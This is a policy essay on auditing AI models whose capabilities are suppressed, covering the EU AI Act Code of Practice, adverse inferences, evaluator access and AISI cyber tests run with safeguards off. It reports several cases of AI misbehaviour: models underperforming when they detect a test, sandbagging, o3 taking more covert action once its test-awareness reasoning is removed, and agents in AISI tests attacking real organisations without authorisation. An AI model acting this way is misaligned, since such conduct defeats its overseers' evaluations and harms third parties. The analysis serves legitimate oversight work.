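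Auditors can look for both problems with something like a road test. They can send the same requests from a known auditor's account and from ordinary paid accounts, then compare the answers. Suppose the model refuses 120 of 200 requests from the auditor's account but only 40 of the same 200 from the others. Such a difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and the developer would have to explain it. Auditors can check for tuning to a benchmark by rewriting the questions as ordinary users might ask them, or by using private questions the developer has never seen.

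A model may perform worse in an audit than in ordinary use because it detects the test, even if nobody trained it to do so. The auditor should reject the low score whether or not the developer caused it, just as regulators can ban a defeat device without proving fraud. A penalty for deception should require evidence that the company deliberately created the discrepancy, or knew about it and didn't disclose it.

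### Four acts by one company

Suppose that, after the poisoning, Cedar did everything that these rules address. The table treats each act separately.

| What Cedar did | Closest rule | What an auditor could reasonably do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned the dangerous chemistry after the poisoning | Rule 407 | Refuse to treat the fix as proof of fault, but still ask what the earlier model knew |
| Told an auditor that no earlier checkpoint existed, without checking | US trade law | Choose the least favourable well-supported estimate of the model's chemistry knowledge |
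| Disobeyed a German court's order to disclose the checkpoint | Product Liability Directive | Note the court's presumption of a defect, but assess capability separately |
| Made its filter stricter for the auditor's account | Ban on defeat devices | Discard the affected results and seek a penalty if Cedar did it knowingly |

Cedar made its product safer, withheld information, disobeyed an order and cheated on a test. Only the first act was suppression in the ordinary sense, and it is the only one the law protects. Cedar could have made the model unlearn the chemistry, kept the earlier checkpoint and let the auditor test both versions without giving anyone grounds for an adverse inference or a penalty.

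## The EU Code of Practice and access to the least restricted version

The European Union also has rules specifically for AI models, and they address which version of a model an evaluator should see. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable models on the market. *Article 55* of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. It does not specify whether they should test a model with or without its safeguards.

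The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of a code of practice drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025 by the European Commission, the EU's executive. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show this by other means. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission's list does not include Meta, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.AI, which have all released open-weight models. What a model can do when it doesn't refuse matters most for models of this kind.

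### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The European Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce the rules. Its AI Office began enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

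The Commission's mildest power, under the European Union's *Article 91* (2024), is to request a company's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, describes the access the European Commission can demand for a model evaluation. This access can include the model's weights, the servers that run it, and "all levels of access granted to employees". The company must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that it can't watch the tests.

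These are strong powers against suppression. If a company's own researchers use a helpful-only model, the Commission can ask for the same access. With the weights, its experts could fine-tune an unlearned model to see which capabilities return. A hidden safeguard like the one Anthropic planned for Fable 5 would probably count as a constraint that impedes the evaluation. But the regulation covers access to a model's existing elements and does not mention checkpoints the company has deleted or versions it never trained.

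Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that intentionally or negligently fails to give access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to incorrect answers, so a company that carelessly and wrongly says it has no helpful-only model could be fined. The fine punishes the company's conduct but, unlike the US trade rule, involves no assumption about the missing facts, including what the model can do.

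So far, the Commission appears to have used only its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office sent the two companies requests after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

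In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes a further round of questions to both companies in November. He also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The groups urge the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

Staffing may limit how often the Commission can do that. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. So for most models, evaluators' access will depend on what companies give them under the Code.

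### What the Code requires for evaluations

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies to test models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, using methods such as prompting, tools, extra computing time and fine-tuning, to minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, including because of sandbagging. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios.

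The minimum of matching the attackers is demanding for an open-weight model, because attackers can fine-tune it. For a closed model, it depends on which attackers the company considers. A company that considered only customers typing prompts could argue that testing with prompts was enough, and it might then miss unlearned knowledge that someone who stole the weights could restore. This argument is weak, because the general duty to avoid underestimating the model still applies, but someone at the AI Office would have to notice the omission and challenge it.

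Appendix 3.3 requires companies to test their safeguards separately, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning. They must then give the AI Office a Model Report that compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is fully elicited. This is close to the before-and-after reporting Bowen and colleagues recommended, except that the full results go to the regulator. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

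Under Appendix 3.4, the people who run the tests should have adequate access to the model, including the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". They should also get relevant training data, past test results and enough time. The appendix gives 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Their engineering support must cover finding and fixing "model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates".

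By agreeing to that last requirement, the companies that signed have accepted that refusals can make a capability score too low, so they can't consistently present a score full of refusals as the model's true ability. Its wording helps less when a model has undergone unlearning or a hidden safeguard has weakened its answers, because neither produces a refusal for an engineer to find. In those cases, evaluators have to rely on the elicitation rule.

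Appendix 3.5 requires companies, with some exceptions, to use qualified independent evaluators and to give them the access, information and time described in Appendix 3.4. After release, Measure 3.5 requires companies to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version and to the corresponding version with the fewest mitigations. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

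### "If it exists"

These provisions do not require a company to create or keep a helpful-only model. A company without one still has a duty to provide the versions with the fewest mitigations, because the words "if it exists" qualify only the helpful-only example. Every model has at least one such version, even if it is only the public model with its filters off.

How much that helps an evaluator depends on the kind of suppression.

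| Suppression | Least restricted version likely to exist | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The same model with the filter off | Nothing that the filter was hiding |
| Refusal training | A helpful-only model, or an earlier checkpoint | A version that follows instructions well, if the company never made one |
| Unlearning | The checkpoint from before unlearning, if the company kept it | The original score, if the company deleted the checkpoint and kept no record |
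| Data filtering | The filtered model itself, unless the company trained an unfiltered twin | A measure of how much the filter kept out |

The gap is small for refusal training. If a company has no helpful-only model, its testers can fine-tune a copy of its model to stop refusing, as FAR.AI did with the Llama 3 models, and the elicitation rule may require them to. The gap is wider for unlearning, because testers can't reliably use fine-tuning to find out what the original model would have scored.

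A helpful-only model can also be the wrong version to ask for. Suppose a company makes a model unlearn virology and then trains a helpful-only version from the result. That version would try to answer any question about viruses but would answer badly. The checkpoint from before unlearning has fewer mitigations, so under the Code's main wording the company should provide that one. An evaluator would do better to ask for a list of every version and its mitigations than for "the helpful-only model".

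It is unclear whether a developer that trained a model both with and without data filtering must provide the unfiltered version. The chapter lists training-data filtering as an example of a safety mitigation, and its glossary treats versions with different mitigations as versions of the same model. Birch, the hypothetical company that trained both versions, might therefore have to provide both, though it could argue that two separately trained networks are two models. Alder, which trained only the filtered version, would comply by providing it without any other safeguards.

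Companies must keep descriptions of their evaluations, results and safety mitigations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. This requirement doesn't cover weights, so the record of a model's score before suppression could outlast the checkpoint that produced it. The chapter's security rules require a company to protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. A company may therefore delete a dangerous version rather than keep protecting it, and any duty to keep checkpoints for auditors would have to come from another source.

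### Disputes over adequate access

Even when a less restricted version exists, a company has some room to argue against sharing it. The list of access types in Appendix 3.4 begins with "as appropriate", and the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Inconvenience would therefore not justify withholding a helpful-only model, but a company could claim that a particular test didn't need one. That claim would be reasonable for a test of general mathematics and hard to defend for a test of biological weapons knowledge.

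Security is a better reason for caution. Companies must consider the risk to the model's security when deciding how much access is adequate, and they must keep the model secure during the evaluation. The chapter also provides for background checks on people who might gain access to unreleased weights. These provisions support supervised testing on the company's own servers more than they support refusing the test.

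Measure 3.5 is firmer. It requires companies to give evaluators access to the version with the fewest mitigations, but lets each company choose a suitable method, such as an interface or on-site access. Companies can still use stricter selection criteria for that version and admit fewer evaluators. This access comes after release, too late for evaluators' findings to inform the decision to release the model.

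The Act's coverage of models inside a company is also uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. A company might similarly question whether it covers a helpful-only version that was never sold. Signatories would struggle to make that argument under the Code, because the glossary's definition of a model for risk assessment includes versions with few or no mitigations.

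### Could suppression earn an exemption?

A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Under Appendix 2, the reference must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have gone through the full risk assessment, and the company must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model must then meet three conditions:

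1. The company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the harm in question.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on light-weight benchmarks of both general capability and the dangerous capability, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

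Because the exemption depends partly on benchmark scores, a company might try to qualify by suppressing its model's scores. Suppose the reference model scores 60 percent on general capability and 50 percent on hazardous biology. A new flagship model scores 75 percent on general capability, and unlearning has cut its biology score from 70 percent to 27 percent. It still doesn't qualify, because its general score is higher than the reference model's. Suppression in one field therefore won't exempt most new flagship models.

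A smaller model built for laboratory work is a harder case. It might score 58 percent on general capability, with the same fall in biology from 70 to 27. Both of the released model's scores would then be below the reference, so it would appear to qualify.

The elicitation rules should prevent this. The company must run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which refers to Appendix 3 and its rules on strong elicitation. If fine-tuning raised the biology score to 62 percent, the model would fail the second condition. A company that knew its unlearning method was weak would also struggle to meet the third condition, because it would know of a difference between the models that could matter once someone fine-tuned the new one.

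The first weak point is that the chapter allows "lighter-touch" evaluations, which need not follow Appendix 3, at other stages of a model's life. A company might claim that light-weight benchmarks are also exempt, though the reference to Measure 3.2 makes that reading unconvincing. The second is that the glossary limits comparisons between models to a single version of each without specifying which. A company could compare the guarded version of its new model with a helpful-only version of the old one, which would make the new model look safer by comparison. A fair comparison requires the same elicitation and level of safeguards for both models.

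If the company gets the exemption wrongly, it also avoids the outside evaluators who might have found the mistake. The AI Office is then the remaining check, because the company must justify the exemption in its Model Report. The most useful evidence the Office could request is the model's biology score before unlearning. If the model never learned the material, a low score properly supports the exemption, and the company benefits from having filtered its data well.

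The chapter's security duties contain a similar exemption for models that are less capable than at least one open-weight model. If a company used suppressed scores to claim this exemption, it could leave the model's weights poorly protected, and a thief could then restore the missing knowledge. This would misuse the exemption, which refers to capabilities rather than scores, but the chapter doesn't prescribe a test for capabilities.

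### When no outside evaluator is available

A company may also go ahead without an outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must explain in its Model Report how it met the conditions. It must also account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose a company applies stronger precautions to models that score 60 percent or more on a biology test. Its own team elicits a score of 52 percent, and its usual safety margin of 5 points raises that to 57. Without an outside evaluation, the company might widen the margin to 10 points, which would give 62 and trigger the stronger precautions. A margin of 7 points would give 59, so they would not apply. The Code gives no formula, so the company chooses the margin, although it must justify its choice to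 the AI Office.

This is milder than an adverse inference. Under the approach borrowed from trade law, an auditor facing an uncooperative developer could have used the 72 percent scored by a comparable model. The Code instead starts with the company's own result and treats it as less certain. That is fair to a company that searched properly for evaluators, because a shortage of them is not evidence about its model. But it would be too lenient towards a company whose terms drove evaluators away, for example because it offered them only the public version.

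The exception does not cover a company that finds evaluators and then withholds the helpful-only model from them. If the access was inadequate, the company has broken its commitment and can't cite that part of the Code as proof that it complies with the Act. But the chapter creates no presumption that the model is dangerous. The nearest provision is the general safety margin, which must allow for evaluations that failed to bring out everything the model could do.

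### How companies have responded

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the practices of eight companies with the Code. The table combines the institute's findings on outside access and on the companies' own elicitation.

| Company and model | Least restricted access given to any outside evaluator | Longest continuous access | Helpful-only version in the company's own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
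| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early snapshots, safeguards not specified | Not specified | Yes, for weapons such as biological and chemical ones |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model without filters | 2 to 3 weeks | Yes, but the tests are not specified |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model with safety filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model without filters | More than 5 weeks | Not mentioned |
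| Z.AI, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model without filters | Not specified | Not mentioned |

For Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, the institute found no mention of either subject.

OpenAI, xAI and Z.AI have all given someone outside the company a version without refusal training (a "helpful-only" version), so developers can meet the Code's requirement. Google's evaluators got past the filters but not the model's trained refusals. This was not a breach, because Google was testing a preview from May 2025, before the Code existed. The same access today would not meet the requirement if Google had a helpful-only version and the risk called for testing it.

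The longest access OpenAI gave evaluators was shorter than the 20 business days that the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. xAI allowed more time but did not name its evaluators. It also did not describe its own elicitation, so the longer access is hard to connect to any result.

Much of this information came from the companies' survey answers. The table shows the best access that any evaluator received rather than typical access. OpenAI listed nine outside organisations, and its entry would be the same if only one of them had used the helpful-only model. The comparison predates enforcement by nine months.

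More recent practice is harder to compare. Anthropic gave METR and AISI early copies of Mythos 5, which is the kind of access Appendix 3.5 describes. The Code requires companies to describe outside evaluators' access in the Model Report, so the AI Office may be able to find out whether the hidden safeguard on AI research was off during those tests. Independent researchers can't find out unless Anthropic publishes that part of the report.

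Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access alone won't solve this problem, because companies still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For suppression, a useful entry would list the versions of the model that existed at the time of the audit, which of them evaluators tested, and why the company withheld the others. Readers could then distinguish a company that never had a less restricted version from one that withheld it.

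## Evaluations run with safeguards switched off

Some developers already let outsiders test their models without all the usual safeguards. AISI has announced voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In the second half of 2026, it used this kind of access to measure how well models can hack.

### Kimi K3 and the leading US models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI published a comparison of the model with the strongest closed models from US companies. The institutes disabled the US models' "system-level safeguards" to reduce refusals and measure the models' maximum capabilities. Kimi K3 seems to have kept its safeguards, but they did not stop it from attempting attacks.

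The first test was ExploitBench, which Anthropic had also used on Fable 5. It measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target. The strongest US models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

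The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model starts with access to the network and tries to complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving between about 20 machines and taking data. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the strongest US models step 28.5. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as the news site TechInformed explains, so a model at step 17 has done less than half the work.

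Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models had finished in six and seven of ten. One success proves that Kimi K3 can do it, but ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would. The true rate could plausibly be from under 1 percent to more than 40 percent.

Kimi K3's scores are lower bounds for other reasons too. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. According to the technology site The Decoder, AISI had also warned that its earlier tests of open models might slightly underestimate the models because it had not tuned the tests to them.

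### The same comparison with safeguards on

Anthropic's ExploitBench results for Claude Fable 5 suggest what the institutes would have found if they had left the safeguards on. The filters flagged almost every attempt. The table shows the average share of the test's milestones reached under each scoring rule.

| How the evaluator handles flagged attempts | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | Below 1% | 32% |
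| Lets Opus 4.8 take over | About 35% | 32% |
| Tests the model without the filters (Mythos 5) | 67% | 32% |

Depending on the scoring rule, Fable 5 with its safeguards on would have looked either very poor at hacking or about as good as Kimi K3, although the underlying model was about twice as good as Kimi K3. The figures come from different teams, and the comparison assumes that Kimi K3's 32 percent is also an average share of milestones. But the differences between the rows are too large for small differences in method to matter much.

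An error in that direction could lead a government to believe that open models had caught up with closed ones, and it might then see little point in guarding the closed ones.

Anthropic's filters may even have affected Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained the model largely on Claude's answers, which would have contained few examples of advanced hacking because the filters block such requests. If so, Anthropic's output filters in effect filtered Moonshot's training data. This account of the training data is speculative, and any such effect was brief, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was much better at writing exploits three months later.

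### Zero Energy

AISI's next major test, Zero Energy, was much harder. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Last Ones contains a deliberate route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new network has no such route, so a model has to find a weakness that its builders unknowingly left.

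*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for the three OpenAI models that AISI tested with their cyber safeguards switched off.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

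Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability under these conditions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78 percent, it would have had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve. At the median cost, the twelve runs would have totaled about $2,000, so expense is no reason to avoid such a test.

The conditions were easier for the models than those at a real company would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated defences but no staff watching for intruders, and that it was smaller than most corporate networks. AISI also set it up incorrectly, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test breaking in separately from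 moving around the network.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which is right for the two Astra models in this environment. The meaning of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures is less clear, because AISI accepts that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### How the result bears on OpenAI's rating

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest risk rating for cybersecurity, "Critical". In August the company said it could not rule that level out, and in September it confirmed the rating in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions without step-by-step human help:

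1. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity.
2. It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's published evidence mostly concerns the first condition. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that details of the flaws in that test had got into the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and during that test the model found and used two more that nobody had reported. Working with experts, the model also broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it.

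AISI's test is relevant to the second condition, and AISI says the results support the rating for both Astra models. That is a fair reading, but the models skipped part of the break-in because of the set-up mistake, so the test did not cover an attack from start to finish.

Irregular, another outside evaluator, was more cautious. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could seriously threaten real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI may define "hardened" differently. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, with scores of 52 and 51 percent. No one was trying to detect the model in Zero Energy, so AISI's result doesn't show how much that weakness would matter.

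The outside evidence doesn't cover every model rated Critical. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's judgement that GPT-6.2 Sol is also Critical, but the Sol model AISI tested was the older GPT-5.6.

This was an easy case for an auditor worried about suppression. OpenAI had already declared the capability and had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, so AISI was confirming a result unfavourable to the developer. Access matters more when a developer claims that its model is safe because it scored badly, since a test with the safeguards off might contradict that claim.

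AISI and OpenAI have both tested whether GPT-6 Astra attacks systems it has been told to leave alone, and AISI's conclusion was less flattering. OpenAI set traps to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when they were supposed to be solving a hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios differed, so both results may be correct, but only OpenAI's would exist if outside evaluators had no access to the models.

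### Filters off, but what about refusal training?

"Safeguards disabled" could mean that the evaluators switched off the output filters, or that they used a model without refusal training. OpenAI treats filters and refusal training as separate layers. *Path to Astra* lists refusals trained into the model first and "system level safety classifiers" second. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how well refusal training resists jailbreaks by testing the model "without the safeguards we use in production", so a model without safeguards, in OpenAI's sense, can still refuse requests.

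For the Kimi K3 comparison, the institutes wrote that they had disabled "system-level" safeguards on the US models. OpenAI uses that term for filters. The institutes also wrote that disabling these safeguards would "reduce" refusals, which fits with the models still being able to refuse. So the US models probably kept their refusal training, and their scores, like Kimi K3's, are lower bounds.

The Astra tests are harder to classify. In its September simulations, AISI turned off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers, which are filters. AISI also says, in an incident report about its other cyber tests, that it can disable developers' filters because it is a "trusted testing partner". For Zero Energy, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) uses the broader phrase "cyber safeguards". Thesis9 takes this to include safety training but cites no source. AISI's usual practice suggests that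 it switched off the filters and left the refusal training in place.

Any remaining tendency to refuse did not stop the two Astra models, which finished every completed run. It could matter for GPT-5.6 Sol, because one refusal can end a long attack. But in OpenAI's tests, Sol refused only 59 percent of jailbreak attempts on cyber topics, compared with 91.5 percent for Astra. If refusals had been the main obstacle in Zero Energy, Astra should have had more trouble than Sol. Sol more likely struggled because it was less capable. In biology, where refusals are common, an auditor might need a helpful-only model to rule them out.

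Even a helpful-only model may underperform on tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do so without getting caught when instructed to. Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted the parts of OpenAI o3's written reasoning where it considered whether it was being tested. This raised o3's rate of covert action from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. Evaluators who can only send prompts can't run this experiment.

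Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models before release, therefore wants evaluators to have the model's raw reasoning and internal signals and permission to fine-tune it, as well as versions with fewer safeguards, including helpful-only ones where useful. It also proposes giving outside evaluators the same kinds of access as a company's own testers, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule, but it is reasonable because it would stop a company from using a helpful-only model for its own risk assessment while giving outsiders only the guarded one.

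### The danger of testing unguarded models

Developers have a good reason to set conditions. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had switched off the cyber filters and given the AI agents open internet access, to match what a capable human attacker would have. It found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets a victim through software or services it relies on.

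The filters might have prevented this, since they are partly meant to block such actions. An evaluator who asks a developer to remove them should therefore be able to show that the test environment is secure. AISI has since tightened its security, and the models in Zero Energy had no internet access.

In October, US agencies led by the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on securing the isolated environments where developers test models. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed guidance on the subject. A developer who insists on a properly isolated test is following good practice, and an auditor should not treat that condition as a refusal.

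### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers can give evaluators more access without sending the model elsewhere by bringing them into the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Its other outside evaluators get less access and narrower publication rights.

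OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Set by an agreed scope |
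| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Narrow | Confidential information |

Neither "employee-like" access nor an "agreed scope" guarantees access to a helpful-only model. At Anthropic, METR's staff should be able to use one if ordinary employees can, but a company may restrict its most dangerous versions to a few specialists. At OpenAI, access depends on what each assessor negotiated. An assessor hired to measure a model's knowledge of pathogens would need a helpful-only version, but one hired to study its honesty might not.

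Evaluators who can talk to the engineers and look through internal records are also much more likely to find out which versions of a model exist, instead of taking the developer's word for it.

A company can reasonably redact details of a filter that an attacker might exploit, but it should not redact the fact that the filter was on or the name of the version tested, because readers need both to interpret a low score. Even a brief statement of which safeguards were active would have resolved the doubt about GPT-5.6 Sol.

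### The US voluntary framework

The US government has its own arrangement for testing models before release, but little about it is public. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that calls for a "voluntary framework" and disclaims any licensing requirement. The framework would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The 30-day maximum is about the length of time that the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

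The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders can't check whether the government asks for models with their filters off, helpful-only versions, or neither. The Kimi K3 comparison shows that CAISI has tested US models without their filters, but it doesn't establish what the framework provides.

It is also doubtful how voluntary the arrangement is. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen this may cooperate even if it expects a bad result, so its cooperation is weak evidence of confidence in its model. A refusal would be stronger evidence that it expects a bad result, because it would be risking a great deal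 to avoid the test.

If the results stay secret, they can inform the government's decisions but not an independent auditor's. The auditor should not hold the secrecy against the developer, who may not be free to publish the results.

### Where an adverse inference is still justified

When evaluators have tested a model without its safeguards, they have much less need to presume what it can do. Nobody has to guess whether GPT-6.2 Astra can attack a hardened network, and OpenAI's use of filters and refusal training is no reason to assume that the company is hiding further hacking skills in the model. The case for an adverse inference against developers who give this kind of access is weak in the fields that evaluators have tested.

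The same practice strengthens the case against a closed-model developer that refuses to allow testing without filters, because it can no longer argue that such testing is impractical when its competitors allow it. If the auditor offers to work on the company's own isolated servers and the company still allows only the guarded version, its refusal is some evidence about the model. This inference requires that the auditor actually asked for access. A company may be absent from AISI's list of cooperating partners only because nobody approached it or because its models are not very capable.

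The auditor should still judge each field separately, as in the trade cases. If a company allows hacking tests but refuses comparable ones in virology, the auditor should not trust a low virology score.

Switching off the filters also reveals nothing about unlearned knowledge. If an unlearned model's developer offers only to switch off the filters, the developer gives up nothing, and the auditor should still treat the low score as a minimum estimate of the model's capability.

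With open-weight models, auditors can remove filters and refusal training themselves, so they rarely need to presume what those safeguards hide. They still depend on the developer for anything it has not published, such as the checkpoint from before unlearning. If the developer has kept that checkpoint and refuses even a supervised test of it, neither Zero Energy nor the Kimi K3 comparison weakens the inference against the developer.

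## Proposals to preserve and share a pre-suppression checkpoint

An auditor can test a pre-suppression checkpoint only if the developer has kept one, and so far developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to do so. Researchers have proposed several ways to give evaluators a less restricted model. Depending on the proposal, a developer would have to share a version it already has, keep one it might otherwise delete, or make one specially.

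### Reporting results from before and after mitigation

Bowen and colleagues, who also ran the case study of four commercial models, make the most demanding proposal. They want AI companies to report what a model can do before any safeguards are added, how reliably the finished model refuses dangerous requests, and how well its safeguards hold up against jailbreaks and fine-tuning. Companies would at least have to tell the public whether the model had crossed each danger threshold. They would share details too sensitive to publish with government safety institutes in confidence, and the institutes would write public summaries. Companies would also have to let government agencies test the "pre-mitigation" model themselves.

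Bowen and colleagues define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing and is at least about as capable as the released model on uncontroversial subjects. Looser terms had caused confusion. For example, Meta had described some models in its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", although they still refused requests. If a company trains a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, there may be no earlier version that fits the definition. The company must then make a helpful-only model for the evaluation. The EU's Code avoids requiring this by including the words "if it exists".

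A company could object that it should be enough to show either that the unguarded model can't do anything dangerous or that the guarded model reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues answer that evaluations should also help people plan for stronger models and for safeguards that fail.

Some of this already happens voluntarily in the United States. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST does not give the share of models with reduced safeguards and the share with safeguards removed, which are very different for an auditor.

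### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and describe what evaluators should be able to do with a model at each one. Each level includes everything in the levels before it.

| Level | Access to the model | When the team thinks it fits |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts to the model, its checkpoints and helpful-only versions; read its written reasoning; switch filters on or off | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
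| AL2 | Fine-tune on any data; change how the model chooses words; see the probabilities of its outputs and the filters' responses | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | See and change the model's internal signals; fine-tune towards any objective; inspect the filters directly | Step-changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the results, or cases where privacy tools make this access safe |

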